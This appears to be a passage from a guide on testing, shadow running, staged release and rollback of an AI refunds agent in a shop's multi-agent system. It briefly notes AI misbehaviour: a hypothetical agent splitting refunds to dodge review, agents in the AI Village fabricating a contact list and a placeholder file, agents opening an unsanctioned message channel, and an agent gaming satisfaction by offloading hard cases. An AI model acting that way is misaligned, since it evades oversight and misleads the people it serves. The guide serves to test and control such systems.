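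A common objection to all these tests is that invented faults may not resemble real ones. An agent could learn to handle a tidy message reading "error: time-out" and still fail when the real service returns half a web page. Iannillo and colleagues therefore based their mix of faults on incident records. They collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers, and had a language model classify 57,240 discussions by type of failure and duration. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and mostly agreed with each other. In the resulting mix, 71.2 per cent of faults are explicit errors, 19.1 per cent are wrong or unusable results returned without an error, and 9.7 per cent are delays or missing replies.

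This makes the mix more realistic, but only partly answers the objection. People report faults that persist and that they can reproduce, and seldom report one that vanished after a second. The study therefore calls its mix a stress profile and does not claim that it gives real failure rates. The content of the faults is still artificial. To imitate a wrong result, the injector replaces about a third of the words with random values, which is easier to spot than a price of £80 that should be £60. The injector does not imitate missing rows, although partial results caused the most wrong answers in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues.

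The shop can build better tests from its own records. The script's logs show how long each outage lasted and contain real error replies from the payment company, which the tester can feed to the agent unchanged. The tester can use the router's logs for rate limits and broken model replies. Wrong values leave no error in any log, but the shop can find some by checking refunds that staff later corrected.

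Real failures also tend to happen together. If the payment company has an outage, the refund request and the lookup that checks whether it went through are both likely to time out. An agent that passes a separate test for each timeout may still pay the refund twice when both occur, so the shop should inject both faults in one run.

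## Rehearsing with the other agents

So far, the refunds agent has worked with dummy tools and with messages that were recorded or written by hand. In the live system, it will exchange messages with three other agents, whose replies will depend on what it sends them. A joint rehearsal runs the refunds agent in the sandbox with working copies of those agents.

### How sound agents fail together

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, explain the danger with an invented retailer. One agent forecasts sales, another orders stock and a third sets prices. The forecasting agent spots a craze for retro games consoles, predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand and tells the other two. The stock agent orders enough consoles to meet the demand expected at current prices. The pricing agent reads the same forecast and raises prices by 250 per cent. Customers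 stop buying just as the consoles arrive, leaving the company with a warehouse full of stock it can't sell.

Each agent would probably pass a test on its own, because ordering more stock and charging more are both sensible responses to a surge in demand. The loss appears only when the two agents run together in a simulation where higher prices reduce demand.

Reid and colleagues call this a deficient theory of mind, meaning that an agent fails to allow for what other agents know or will do. It is one of their six failure modes, shown here with examples from the shop:

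| Failure mode | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure: one agent's error becomes the next one's starting point | The order-lookup agent names the wrong returned item, and the refunds agent correctly calculates the refund for that item |
| Communication failure: a message loses or changes its meaning | "Label issued" becomes "parcel returned" |
| Monoculture collapse: similar models share a blind spot | The refunds agent and the reviewer use one model, and both misread the same receipt |
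| Conformity bias: agents give way to one another | The reviewer objects, the refunds agent insists, and the reviewer approves |
| Deficient theory of mind | The refunds agent leaves out a fraud warning because it assumes the reviewer can see it |
| Mixed motives: agents pursue targets that conflict | The refunds agent, scored on cases settled, splits a large refund to stay below the sum that needs review |

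Reid and colleagues had few real failures to draw on, because companies seldom publish them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a later Gradient Institute report, describes one that happened in public. In the AI Village, an experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent looked for the list and created an empty file named after it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people told them it did not exist. The agents used models from different companies, so mixing models does not always prevent this kind of failure.

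Using one model throughout is probably worse. The same report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the refunds agent, its approval is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Setting up the rehearsal

Reid and colleagues say that a simulation should include the environment, the agents with their tools and memory, the channels and databases that connect them, and controls such as permissions and monitoring. Every other agent should run in its live configuration. If the shop replaced the reviewer with a cheaper model to save money, the test wouldn't show how the refunds agent works with the live reviewer. The agents should also have no channels beyond their live ones, since OpenAI's agents used a package service to exchange messages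 in July 2026.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions. The shop could connect the refunds agent to the order-lookup agent, then add the reviewer and finally the router. If a fault appears only after the reviewer joins, the tester can start by investigating that change.

In earlier tests, the shop restored the same memory before every case. The rehearsal also needs long sequences of perhaps 200 cases in which memories and shared files build up, because earlier messages affect what an agent does later. After each sequence, the tester restores everything to the starting point and runs the sequence again. Each full run counts as one independent case. If the agents fall into a harmful habit in one run out of ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of five runs. The shop needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent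 chance of seeing it.

The shop runs each sequence with the script and again with the refunds agent, keeping the complaints, order records, dates, peer versions and starting memories the same. The router's description of the refunds service has to change because it is part of what the shop wants to introduce, but an upgrade to the reviewer should wait. If the reviewer changed too and wrong payments increased, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

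The comparison should cover all the system's customers, including those who don't want a refund. For both versions, the shop can record how many cases end correctly, how long customers wait, how many cases go to staff and how many model calls it pays for. Suppose the refunds agent asks the order-lookup agent four questions per case. At 2,000 refunds a week, that adds 8,000 lookups the script didn't need. Customers who only want to track a parcel may then wait longer, and the refunds agent's own score would not show that delay.

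Reid and colleagues also suggest a direct test of theory of mind. Before acting, each agent writes one sentence predicting what the others will do, and the tester compares the predictions with what happens. The refunds agent might repeatedly predict that the reviewer will check the delivery record, even though the reviewer sees only a summary. Writing predictions could make an agent more careful, so the shop should keep these runs separate from the ones it scores.

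### Routing old cases again

A router usually chooses between agents by reading a short description of each one. With *TCAndon-Router* (2026), the operator adds an agent by appending its description to the list, without retraining the router. But the router then reads the new description whenever it routes a message, so the new agent can take work that used to go to other agents.

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested a workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools. They routed the same 731 requests with increasingly long lists of agents, and the router's F1 score fell by 14.9 points as the list grew from 10 agents to all 110. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen tools that were right) with recall (the share of right tools that the router chose). With the full list, the router wrongly picked a general-purpose agent over a specialist in 19 per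 cent of its choices.

Part of the fall came from a doubling in the average number of acceptable tools per request, from 1.6 to 3.2. Even a router that picked a good tool lost marks for leaving out the others. But precision also fell, from 68 to 60 per cent, and the extra acceptable tools cannot explain that.

Small systems may have the same problem. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, the score fell from 0.558 with five agents to 0.491 with ten. The difference is about 11 of 165 questions, so some of it could be chance. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to the router's lack of experience with the new agents. To address this, they generate warm-up tasks that probe a new agent's strengths and weaknesses, let the router attempt them, and turn the results into short written rules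 that the router reads before later decisions.

If no set of rules helps, their method hides the new agent from the router. They prove that, with this fallback, performance cannot fall on average as agents join. The proof assumes that adding an agent doesn't affect cases that don't use it. This could be false if the agents share a limit on model calls. The shop can check the assumption by running old cases with the refunds agent installed but hidden.

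Microsoft's *Agent Onboarding Process for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a more ordinary procedure, used for an online retailer's assistant. A fast filter compares the customer's message with sample phrases for each agent and picks out likely candidates, and a language model then makes the choice. To add an agent, the team does the following:

1. It checks that the agent's name is unique and its description clearly different from the others. "TV shows and schedules" and "TV programs and timings" would be too close.
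2. It compares the new agent's sample phrases with existing ones and rewrites any that overlap.
3. It adds the phrases temporarily to a copy of the filter outside the live system.
4. It runs a "golden dataset" of past queries with the expected agents and answers, and measures how often the right agent is among the filter's top five and how often the system calls it.
5. It revises the phrases and descriptions until the results are good enough, then adds the new agent's cases to the dataset.

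Authorised reviewers have to approve each change. Microsoft reports that, in 2,370 scenarios with 26 agents, the right agent was in the top five 98 per cent of the time and the system called it 95 per cent of the time. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no comparison with a system that skipped the procedure. The rates also combine all the agents. Each agent has about 91 scenarios on average, so the system could stop calling one agent entirely and still score 96 per cent if it got everything else right.

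The shop should therefore count results separately for each destination. Suppose it routes 1,000 old messages with the script's description and again with the refunds agent's:

| Right destination | Messages | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 500 | 480 | 455 |
| Refunds | 300 | 240 | 288 |
| Staff, suspected fraud | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| Staff, other reasons | 150 | 135 | 138 |
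| **Total** | **1,000** | **901** | **915** |

The total improves by 14, but correct routing of suspected fraud drops from 92 to 68 per cent. Fourteen fraud cases went from being routed correctly to incorrectly, and 2 went from incorrectly to correctly. If the new description had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 240 tries. For a baseline, the shop should also route the messages twice with the old description.

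For the shop, adding one sentence to the description that excludes suspected fraud would be better than adding examples until the errors disappear. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) warns that adding examples does not scale, because the router ends up with a near-complete copy of what each agent knows, possibly including confidential information. The shop would also need ordinary code that sends flagged accounts to staff before they reach the router. It then has to route all 1,000 messages again, since the new sentence may change where other messages go.

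The messages should be real, because Gillespie and Perry's routers scored 10 to 15 points lower on 1,435 messages from users than on requests written by a language model. Their annotators often disagreed about which tool was best but agreed on at least one acceptable tool for 94 per cent of the messages. The shop should likewise label each message with every acceptable destination. For example, a message that asks where a parcel is and requests a refund could reasonably go to either agent.

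### Partners the candidate has not met

Even a successful rehearsal tests the new agent only with the current versions of the other agents. Suppose the developers tuned the refunds agent while the order-lookup agent was writing "parcel in" for returned goods. If a later version of the order-lookup agent writes "inbound scan complete" instead, the refunds agent may keep waiting for a parcel that has already arrived.

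The test for this is a table in which every version of the candidate works with every version of a peer. These invented figures give the share of refunds settled correctly:

| | Live lookup agent | Next version | Held-out version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds agent A | 94% | 91% | 63% |
| Refunds agent B | 90% | 89% | 86% |

A *held-out* partner is one that nobody used while developing the candidate. Here it could be a lookup agent with a different model and a new prompt. Version A is better today, but B is the safer choice if the shop expects to change its lookup agent soon.

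The idea comes from older research on agents that learn by practice. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues described the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything beforehand. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents that scored very well with their training partners often did badly with strangers, because each team had developed private conventions. *Melting Pot*, a 2021 test suite from DeepMind, scored agents with partners they had not trained with.

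Agents built on language models share English, so their conventions should be less private, but the lookup agent's change of phrase shows how a convention could still matter. Some newer agents try to adapt to the agents they work with. "Hypothetical Minds" (2024) describes an agent that writes down guesses about another agent's strategy and keeps those that best predict that agent's behaviour. Such an agent may cope better with strangers, but the shop would still need the table to check whether it does.

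### When messages go wrong

Agents that work well together can still fail if a message between them goes astray. The shop can inject these faults in the same way as tool faults:

| Fault | Test | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | The lookup agent's reply never arrives | Ask once more, then hand the case to staff |
| Delayed | The reply arrives after staff have taken over | Take no action |
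| Repeated | The router delivers one complaint twice | Make one payment |
| Altered | "Not received" arrives as "received" | Check the order database before paying |
| Sent to the wrong agent | The refunds agent gets a reply meant for the reviewer, about another order | Reject it, because the order number does not match |

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such faults. It used 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker's evidence passes through a verifier to a decision agent. The flat layout also sends the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence.

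Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults, 18,900 runs in total. One fault was a lost request to the worker. In the other five, the worker's evidence was missing, incomplete, altered, out of date or too late. The main experiment did not include delivery to the wrong agent.

Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. With faults, the flat layout still succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential layout and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. These figures are a poor guide to how often live systems fail, because every run in the comparison had a fault, and most of the faults hit the evidence at a point where the sequential and hierarchical layouts had no other copy. The flat layout had a second route, which carried a copy made before the fault.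 When a fault struck before the routes split, the flat layout's advantage was less than one percentage point.

A lost message also does less harm if the agents have another chance to get the information. In one set of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a tool result while the worker was still gathering data. The worker received a later table of results in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

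Incomplete messages are the hardest to notice. Among failures with full records, 76.2 per cent of those caused by incomplete evidence were silent, meaning that the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. None of those caused by lost or late evidence was silent. In one run, the verifier accepted a readable message that lacked three required fields. The shop's tests should therefore include a reply that arrives on time and reads well but is missing its fraud warning.

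Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection in a smaller study of 1,098 runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9 per cent of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing or inconsistent fixed the remaining 32.1 per cent. The two methods fixed different failures, so the shop needs both.

Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is correct. In the sequential layout, it fixed all 18 runs when the fault affected only the original message, but none of 18 when it also affected the replacement. The refunds agent should therefore check a doubtful reply against the order database instead of asking the lookup agent again.

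A correct final result can hide an earlier error. In one group of flat-layout runs with faults, every task succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The results were still correct because of the second route. Someone who looked only at the success rate could later remove that route to save money without knowing that the results depended on it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends replacing free text between agents with fixed fields. In its example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office. If the request is a form, the empty departure field makes the booking agent stop and ask. The shop could require an order number, a fraud flag and a parcel status of received, not received or unknown. A form exposes missing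 values but not wrong ones, so catching altered messages still requires a check against the database.

### Tracing a fault and replacing a peer

To see how a fault spreads, the tester has to match each step of the faulty run with the same step of a normal one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, llmmas-otel, that does this. It divides a run into *spans*, timed records of single operations such as a model call, a tool call, or a message being sent or received. A message's span holds the sender, the receiver, an identifier and a hash of the content.

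For the faulty run, the tester writes a rule such as "delay the planner's message to the coder by one second". The tool records the fault on the span where it occurred, so the two traces keep the same structure and the tester can compare them side by side. The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages, but the shop would itself have to add support for repeating, altering or misdirecting them.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested it on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, running each of 30 tasks five times. Delaying one message by a second made a run 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs accounted for most of the average increase. As with tool faults, the shop needs pairs of normal runs for comparison.

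Whole agents can fail, as well as individual messages. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately putting a malfunctioning agent into the simulation. The shop could use a lookup agent that invents order details, or a reviewer that approves everything. Suppose the refunds agent makes 12 bad proposals in 400 cases and the normal reviewer stops 9 of them. The rehearsal shows three wrong payments with the normal reviewer and 12 with the reviewer that approves everything. The refunds agent has the same faults in both tests, so the difference shows how much the shop relies on the reviewer to catch them. A strong model in charge may not be enough protection. In Shao and colleagues' tests, performance could collapse even with Gemini 3 Pro as the router when the pool contained many malfunctioning agents.

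### Choosing which combinations to run

Testing every combination soon takes too many model calls. Suppose the router, the lookup agent and the reviewer each have three versions that matter: the live one, the previous one that a rollback would restore, and the next one. That makes 27 combinations. If each combination is tested with 29 starts of 200 cases, the refunds agent would have to handle 156,600 cases, or about 2.3 million model calls at 15 calls per case.

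Software testers often reduce such a set by requiring only that every pair of versions appears together at least once. Nine of the 27 combinations are enough. The shop could give the live combination all 29 starts and the other eight three starts each, for 10,600 cases. This plan can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together, and three starts will reveal only frequent problems.

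The shop should add combinations where a failure would be serious or where it expects a change soon. Zhou and colleagues' results can help it decide what to vary when testing message faults. On 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model corrected 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the failures, while switching to the flat layout corrected 19.3 to 27.0 per cent. If the shop can add only one more variation to those tests, a second route for the evidence is probably more informative than a second model.

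A routing test takes about one model call per old message, so the shop doesn't need to select cases and can route all 1,000 messages again after every change to a description. If the routing of suspected fraud has become worse, the shop can fix it before it runs longer rehearsals.

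## Shadow running, limited release and rollback

By the end of the rehearsal, the refunds agent has worked with all its peers, but every complaint it has read was old or invented. During shadow running, it reads current complaints while the script still makes the payments. If that goes well, the shop can let the agent pay a few customers itself, as long as the shop can stop the agent and switch back to the script.

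### Shadow running step by step

Whenever the router sends a complaint to the script, it also sends a copy to the refunds agent. The copy should include the order record as it stood when the complaint arrived, because the script pays a simple refund in milliseconds, while the agent takes several seconds to decide. If the agent reads the live record, it may find that the customer already has the money and sensibly propose no payment. The shop would then count this as a disagreement between the agent and the script, even though the test caused it.

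During the shadow run, the refunds agent gets credentials that let it read orders but not make payments, send emails or write to shared memory. Telling it in the prompt not to act would be much weaker protection. When it calls the payment tool, the gateway logs the request as a proposal and ends the run. The agent's questions can also affect the live system. If the order-lookup agent remembers earlier conversations, a question from the refunds agent could change what it later tells a live agent, so the shop should give the refunds agent its own copy of the lookup agent.

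Qin and colleagues record differences in the output, the policy warnings and the course of the run. In the shop, the script might refund £60 where the agent proposes £80. The two might also agree on £60 even though the agent tried to open a file it had no right to read, or asked for the same order nine times. Comparing only the amounts would miss the last two problems.

**Reviewing disagreements.** The script can be wrong, so a disagreement should not count against the agent until someone has checked it. A reviewer who knows the refund rules should see both decisions without knowing which system made which. If the two differ on 300 of the week's 2,000 refunds, the reviewer could read every one of those cases that has a fraud warning or a large difference in the amount, and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should also read some cases where the two agree, because both might make the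 same mistake, such as refunding the list price of a coat bought on sale. For complaints that the script passes to staff, the reviewer should compare the agent's decision with the staff's.

### What the shadowed agent never meets

A shadowed agent doesn't receive the results of its own actions. Suppose a customer complains about a torn lining. The agent would ask for a photograph, but the script passes the case to staff, who offer £20. The customer never sees the agent's request, so they accept the £20 and never send a photograph.

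From that point on, the agent's case diverges from the real one. As with recorded histories, the shop can either ask the agent for its next decision at each point in the real conversation or let it finish the case in the sandbox, where the customer's replies no longer come from live traffic.

The peers also respond to the incumbent script, not the new agent. The live reviewer sees only the script's proposals, so the agent never has to answer an objection to its own. It is worth having a copy of the reviewer judge the agent's proposals, but no customer would receive the result. A shadow run of any length can't show whether customers would accept the agent's decisions or learn to exploit it, or what the agent would do when a live payment times out.

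A similar problem arises with robots, because two programs can't move one arm at the same time. Qin and colleagues therefore run the shadowed version in a parallel simulator, where it receives the results of its own movements, but only as the simulator predicts them.

### An experiment with staged upgrades

Qin and colleagues tested a full sequence of compatibility checks, sandbox, shadow running, activation, monitoring and rollback. A simulated robot arm had to grasp, align and place objects, and in each of six rounds it was offered a new version of one of these skills. Some versions were better than the old one. Others had a deliberate fault, such as a changed input format, wider permissions or more aggressive movements. The experiment compared staged admission with installing every new version immediately and with never upgrading. These are the averages for the final round over 15 random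 seeds:

| | No upgrades | Immediate installation | Staged admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a policy | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is a newly installed version that leads to unsafe behaviour, so the 60 per cent does not mean that the arm moved dangerously 60 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of 49 points is what results when each seed scores either 0 or 100, so nine of the 15 seeds probably ended with an unsafe version in control. The difference from staged admission is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

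The effect on performance is less clear. The task completion rate was 5.5 percentage points lower with staged admission than with immediate installation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. On average, immediate installation gained 7.4 points over never upgrading and staged admission gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that staged admission keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. An operator might still accept the smaller gain to avoid unsafe versions.

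Shadow running alone found 40 per cent of the regressions detected before activation. The sandbox found no cases in which a new version kept retrying, while shadow running found eight per seed. Shadow running also found 17 cases per seed, missed by the sandbox, in which behaviour drifted towards a policy limit. But these are counts of detections, and one faulty version can produce several, so the share of faulty versions that only shadow running would stop is probably much smaller than 40 per cent. Qin and colleagues calculated that without shadow running, the share of faulty versions caught would have fallen from 75 to 66.7 per cent, a difference of two of the 24 faulty versions, and unsafe activations would have risen from 0 to 6.2 per cent.

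In similar calculations for the other stages, unsafe activations rose to 8.3 per cent without rollback, 10.4 per cent without monitoring and 12.5 per cent without the sandbox. Most of these figures come from recalculating old records with one stage switched off, not from rerunning the experiment, so they miss any change in behaviour that removing a stage would cause. The paper reports reruns for two of the six reduced versions, on five seeds, with results within two points of the calculated ones.

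Another weakness is that Qin and colleagues built the faults to violate the properties that their checks measure, so the checks had a good chance of finding them. There were only eight kinds of fault, and each kind got the same scores on all three skills, so the 24 faulty versions provide less evidence than 24 different faults would. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator, so the experiment can't show how much shadow running reveals when the inputs come from real people.

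Some of the paper's figures also disagree. Its description of the method gives five seeds and eight rounds, but the main results have 15 and six. Unsafe activations under immediate installation are 60 per cent in one table and 40 per cent in another. That gap could be chance, since the second table used five seeds and 40 per cent would be two of them. The screening figures conflict more seriously. In the main screening test, staged admission caught 75 per cent of faulty versions and had a "false accept rate" of zero. In a test of different operating conditions, it caught 100 per cent but had a rate of 54 to 64 per cent. The paper defines this rate as the share of faulty versions that are activated, which can't be above half if every faulty version is caught. The surrounding text suggests that the higher figures count good versions that were rejected. If so, staged admission turned away more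 than half of the improvements in that test.

The experiment is good evidence that installing every new version unchecked is dangerous when many are faulty. But it gives the shop little reason to expect any particular detection rate, including 40 per cent, from its own shadow run.

### A small share of real refunds

The refunds agent first pays refunds during limited release. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A controller sends a fraction of the traffic to the new version for a set period, monitors the measurements, and then sends the new version either all of the traffic or none.

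The fraction of traffic is only one way to limit the harm. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar also suggests restricting which customers the agent serves, which tools and data it can use, how many calls it makes, how long it runs and how much it spends. The shop's plan might be:

| Share of refunds | Cases a week | Extra limits | Cases needed before the next step |
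|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Staff approve every payment | 40 |
| 5% | 100 | £100 a refund, £1,500 a day in total | 300 |
| 25% | 500 | £250 a refund, £7,500 a day in total | 3,000 |
| 100% | 2,000 | The normal refund rules | Monitoring continues |

Ordinary code enforces the money limits. The daily total limits the loss from many small mistakes, which a cap on each refund would not.

The shop should choose customers at random and keep each customer with the same system throughout. If it assigned each message separately, someone could ask the agent for a refund in the morning and get the script when they followed up in the afternoon. The script should handle the comparison group during the same weeks, because refunds in January differ from refunds in November.

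Even a random comparison can mislead when both systems share their peers. If the refunds agent slows the lookup agent by sending it too many questions, the script's customers also wait longer, so the comparison shows no harm. The shop should therefore also compare the whole system's waiting times with those from before the release. The delay may not appear until a later step, because at 5 per cent the agent's four questions per case add only 400 lookups a week, compared with 8,000 at full volume.

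### How a bank does it

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, releases a new version of a support agent. The new version starts with 1 to 5 per cent of the traffic. The bank tracks how many customers solve their problem without staff, how satisfied they are, how often the agent hands over to a person and how often something fails. The agent is meant to hand over when a request falls outside its written procedures, when it can't get the data it needs or when its confidence is low.

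The main case study is an agent that answers "Where is my card?" The bank built ten variants, used offline scores to discard weak ones, and started each live variant at a 1 per cent share before increasing it. The earliest variant could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. As the bank gained experience with the agent, it let later variants also track deliveries, notice frustration and send a replacement card. Compared with the earliest variant, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and the share of customers who needed no staff rose by 29 points. Satisfaction was still 10 points lower than with expert human agents.

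Much of this gain may come from giving the agent useful tools, since the earliest variant could do so little. The figures are the bank's own, and the paper doesn't state how long each step lasted, what result would have stopped a release or whether any was stopped. The paper shows that a large company uses small starting shares, but it doesn't establish that 1 to 5 per cent is the right range for others.

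The case shows why a release needs several measures. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff, which leaves it with the easy ones. In another of the bank's five deployments, an agent that explains products raised satisfaction by 12.3 points, while the share of customers who needed no staff fell by 1.5 points. A rule based on satisfaction alone would have missed this fall, which the bank attributes to temporary failures of requests to the language model.

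The live results also support testing offline first. Among the variants that reached customers, those with fewer offline failures generally had higher customer satisfaction. The evidence covers only about ten variants of one agent, already selected using the same kind of offline score, so the pattern may not hold for worse variants.

### What 300 cases can reveal

One per cent of a large bank's conversations may be thousands of cases a day, but for the shop it is 20 a week. The agent would need 15 weeks to handle 300 refunds at that rate, or three weeks at 5 per cent.

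If the agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, 300 independent cases have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error, by the formula used for the pass criteria. If it gets 0.1 per cent wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. Such an agent would finish this step without a mistake about three times out of four, but would make two mistakes a week at full volume.

Collecting the 3,000 cases needed to detect the lower rate reliably would take 30 weeks at 5 per cent of traffic, but only six at 25 per cent. This is a good reason to increase the share in steps, with the money limits still in place, instead of staying at 5 per cent.

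The calculation is also right only if somebody notices each error, and customers rarely report refunds that are too large. If the shop's checks find only half of the wrong refunds, the chance of finding at least one in 300 cases at a 1 per cent error rate falls from 95 to 78 per cent. During limited release, the shop should therefore use code to check every payment against the order, which is quick, and have a person read a sample of the conversations.

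### When to stop and when to promote

The shop writes its stop rules before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result:

- If the agent pays one refund twice or pays more than the customer spent, the release stops at once.
- If it makes a third wrong refund of any kind in the first 300 cases, the release stops.
- If the lookup agent's typical response time doubles, the release stops.
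- If the check on payments produces no data for an hour, the release stops.

The last rule is needed because a broken monitor looks much like a day without problems. *Harbormaster* (Sharma, 2026), which describes a system that looks for suspicious ship movements, reports two metric-labelling mistakes that each disabled an automatic scaling path without raising an error. A stop rule that reads a mislabelled metric could fail in the same way, so the shop should feed each rule a simulated bad result before the release and confirm that the agent stops.

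A limit on the number of errors is easy to monitor continuously. Lonkar warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid for one planned look at the data, not for daily checks. With ten evenly spaced looks at a test that has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. The rule about a third wrong refund avoids this problem because the shop can calculate its error rates for the whole 300 cases beforehand:

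| Agent's true error rate | Chance that the release stops within 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 3% | 99% |

The rule will nearly always stop a bad agent and seldom stop a very good one. If an agent's true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of stopping it is close to even. If the shop considers that rate unacceptable, it could stop the release at the second error. This raises the chance of stopping such an agent to 80 per cent, but it also stops 12 per cent of releases in which the true rate is 0.2 per cent.

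Sharma's design instead sets an allowance for errors over a period. Before each increase in traffic, it checks how quickly the new version is using up that allowance. If the shop allows 1 per cent of refunds to be wrong over four weeks and the agent gets 10 per cent wrong, it will use up the allowance in less than three days. This check reveals a sudden fault faster than a monthly average would. Sharma tested the sequence of stages only in synthetic drills.

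**Who may stop it.** Lonkar requires a named authority who can stop the release. The software should apply the four rules automatically, and any member of the support staff should also be able to stop the agent. Only the person responsible for the release should be able to restart it, after recording why it stopped. Giving staff this power is not enough if they hesitate to use it. In OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, the on-call staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

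To be promoted, the agent must finish the three weeks without a stop and meet, on live cases, the acceptance rule the shop wrote at the start. The shop also has to wait for late results. A customer may notice a missing refund only when the card statement arrives, so the last cases need several weeks before anyone counts them as correct. The agent must stay frozen throughout, because any change restarts the count of cases.

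Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, points out that a system that passed can later fall short because the data it receives change, even if nobody has changed the system itself. The shop should therefore keep the stop rules running after full admission.

### Why restoring the script undoes so little

Rollback sends new refund complaints back to the script. On its own, it does nothing about cases the agent has already handled or is still handling.

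Restoring the old version can fail. In a simulation, Qin and colleagues activated upgraded robot skills, then introduced noisy sensors, unfamiliar object positions, delayed motors or all of these together. The system returned to safe operation in 79.6 per cent of 240 attempts (the paper's summary gives 79.8), with little difference between the kinds of disturbance. About one rollback in five failed, even though the simulator could reset the arm instantly. Rollback could be harder with a real arm, which might be holding something.

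The shop has no arm to move, but it does have payments, messages and memories:

| What the agent did | What remains after rollback | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a customer twice | The customer has both payments | Ask for one back, or write it off |
| Promised a refund that the rules forbid | The customer expects the money | Staff decide whether to honour the promise, then write to the customer |
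| Told a customer to return the wrong coat | The coat is in the post | Warn the warehouse, pay the postage and send the coat back |
| Saved "no receipt needed" in shared memory | The other agents still read it | Remove the note and recheck the cases that used it |

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It seldom restores the original situation. The customer may have spent the second payment, and people will still remember the first email after a correction. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before release and putting stricter controls on them. The shop could, for example, hold each payment for an hour so that staff can cancel it before the money leaves. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the shop would have fewer wrong refunds to compensate for.

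Compensating actions can go wrong too. If the request to recover £60 times out and the software sends it again, the shop might take £120 from the customer. Each compensating action needs its own idempotency key and a check on the ledger, as the original payment did. Staff or ordinary code should carry out these actions, because the shop has just stopped trusting the refunds agent.

**Cases in progress.** When the release stops, the agent may be in the middle of 15 conversations. The script can't continue them because it can't interpret the earlier messages. It's reasonable to let the agent finish if the shop is withdrawing it for being slow, but not if it has been paying people twice. In that case, the gateway should block the agent's tools at once and send the 15 conversations to staff, with a list of the payments the agent has already requested.

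Shared memory is hard to roll back because other agents also write to it and build on each other's notes. If the last snapshot from before the release is three weeks old, restoring it also deletes three weeks of correct notes from the other agents. The shop could instead label every note with the version that wrote it and delete only the refunds agent's notes, but this misses notes that other agents based on them. For example, the lookup agent may have read "no receipt needed" and included it in a summary of the returns policy saved under its own name.

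The shop can find such notes only if each note lists the earlier notes that the agent writing it had read. This may still flag too many, because an agent can read a note without using it. Until the refunds agent is promoted, it is simpler to keep its notes in a separate area that its peers can't read. To remove the agent's notes, the shop then only has to delete that area. However, the release no longer tests how the notes affect the peers, so the shop should test that in the rehearsal.

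The shop could also rebuild the memory by restoring the snapshot and replaying the logged changes made since then, except the refunds agent's. Sharma shows that a database can replay changes safely if it accepts only those newer than the data it already holds. But this protects only the stored data. Replay can still add the same audit record twice in Sharma's system, and a careless replay in the shop could resend three weeks of emails.

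### Rehearsing the removal

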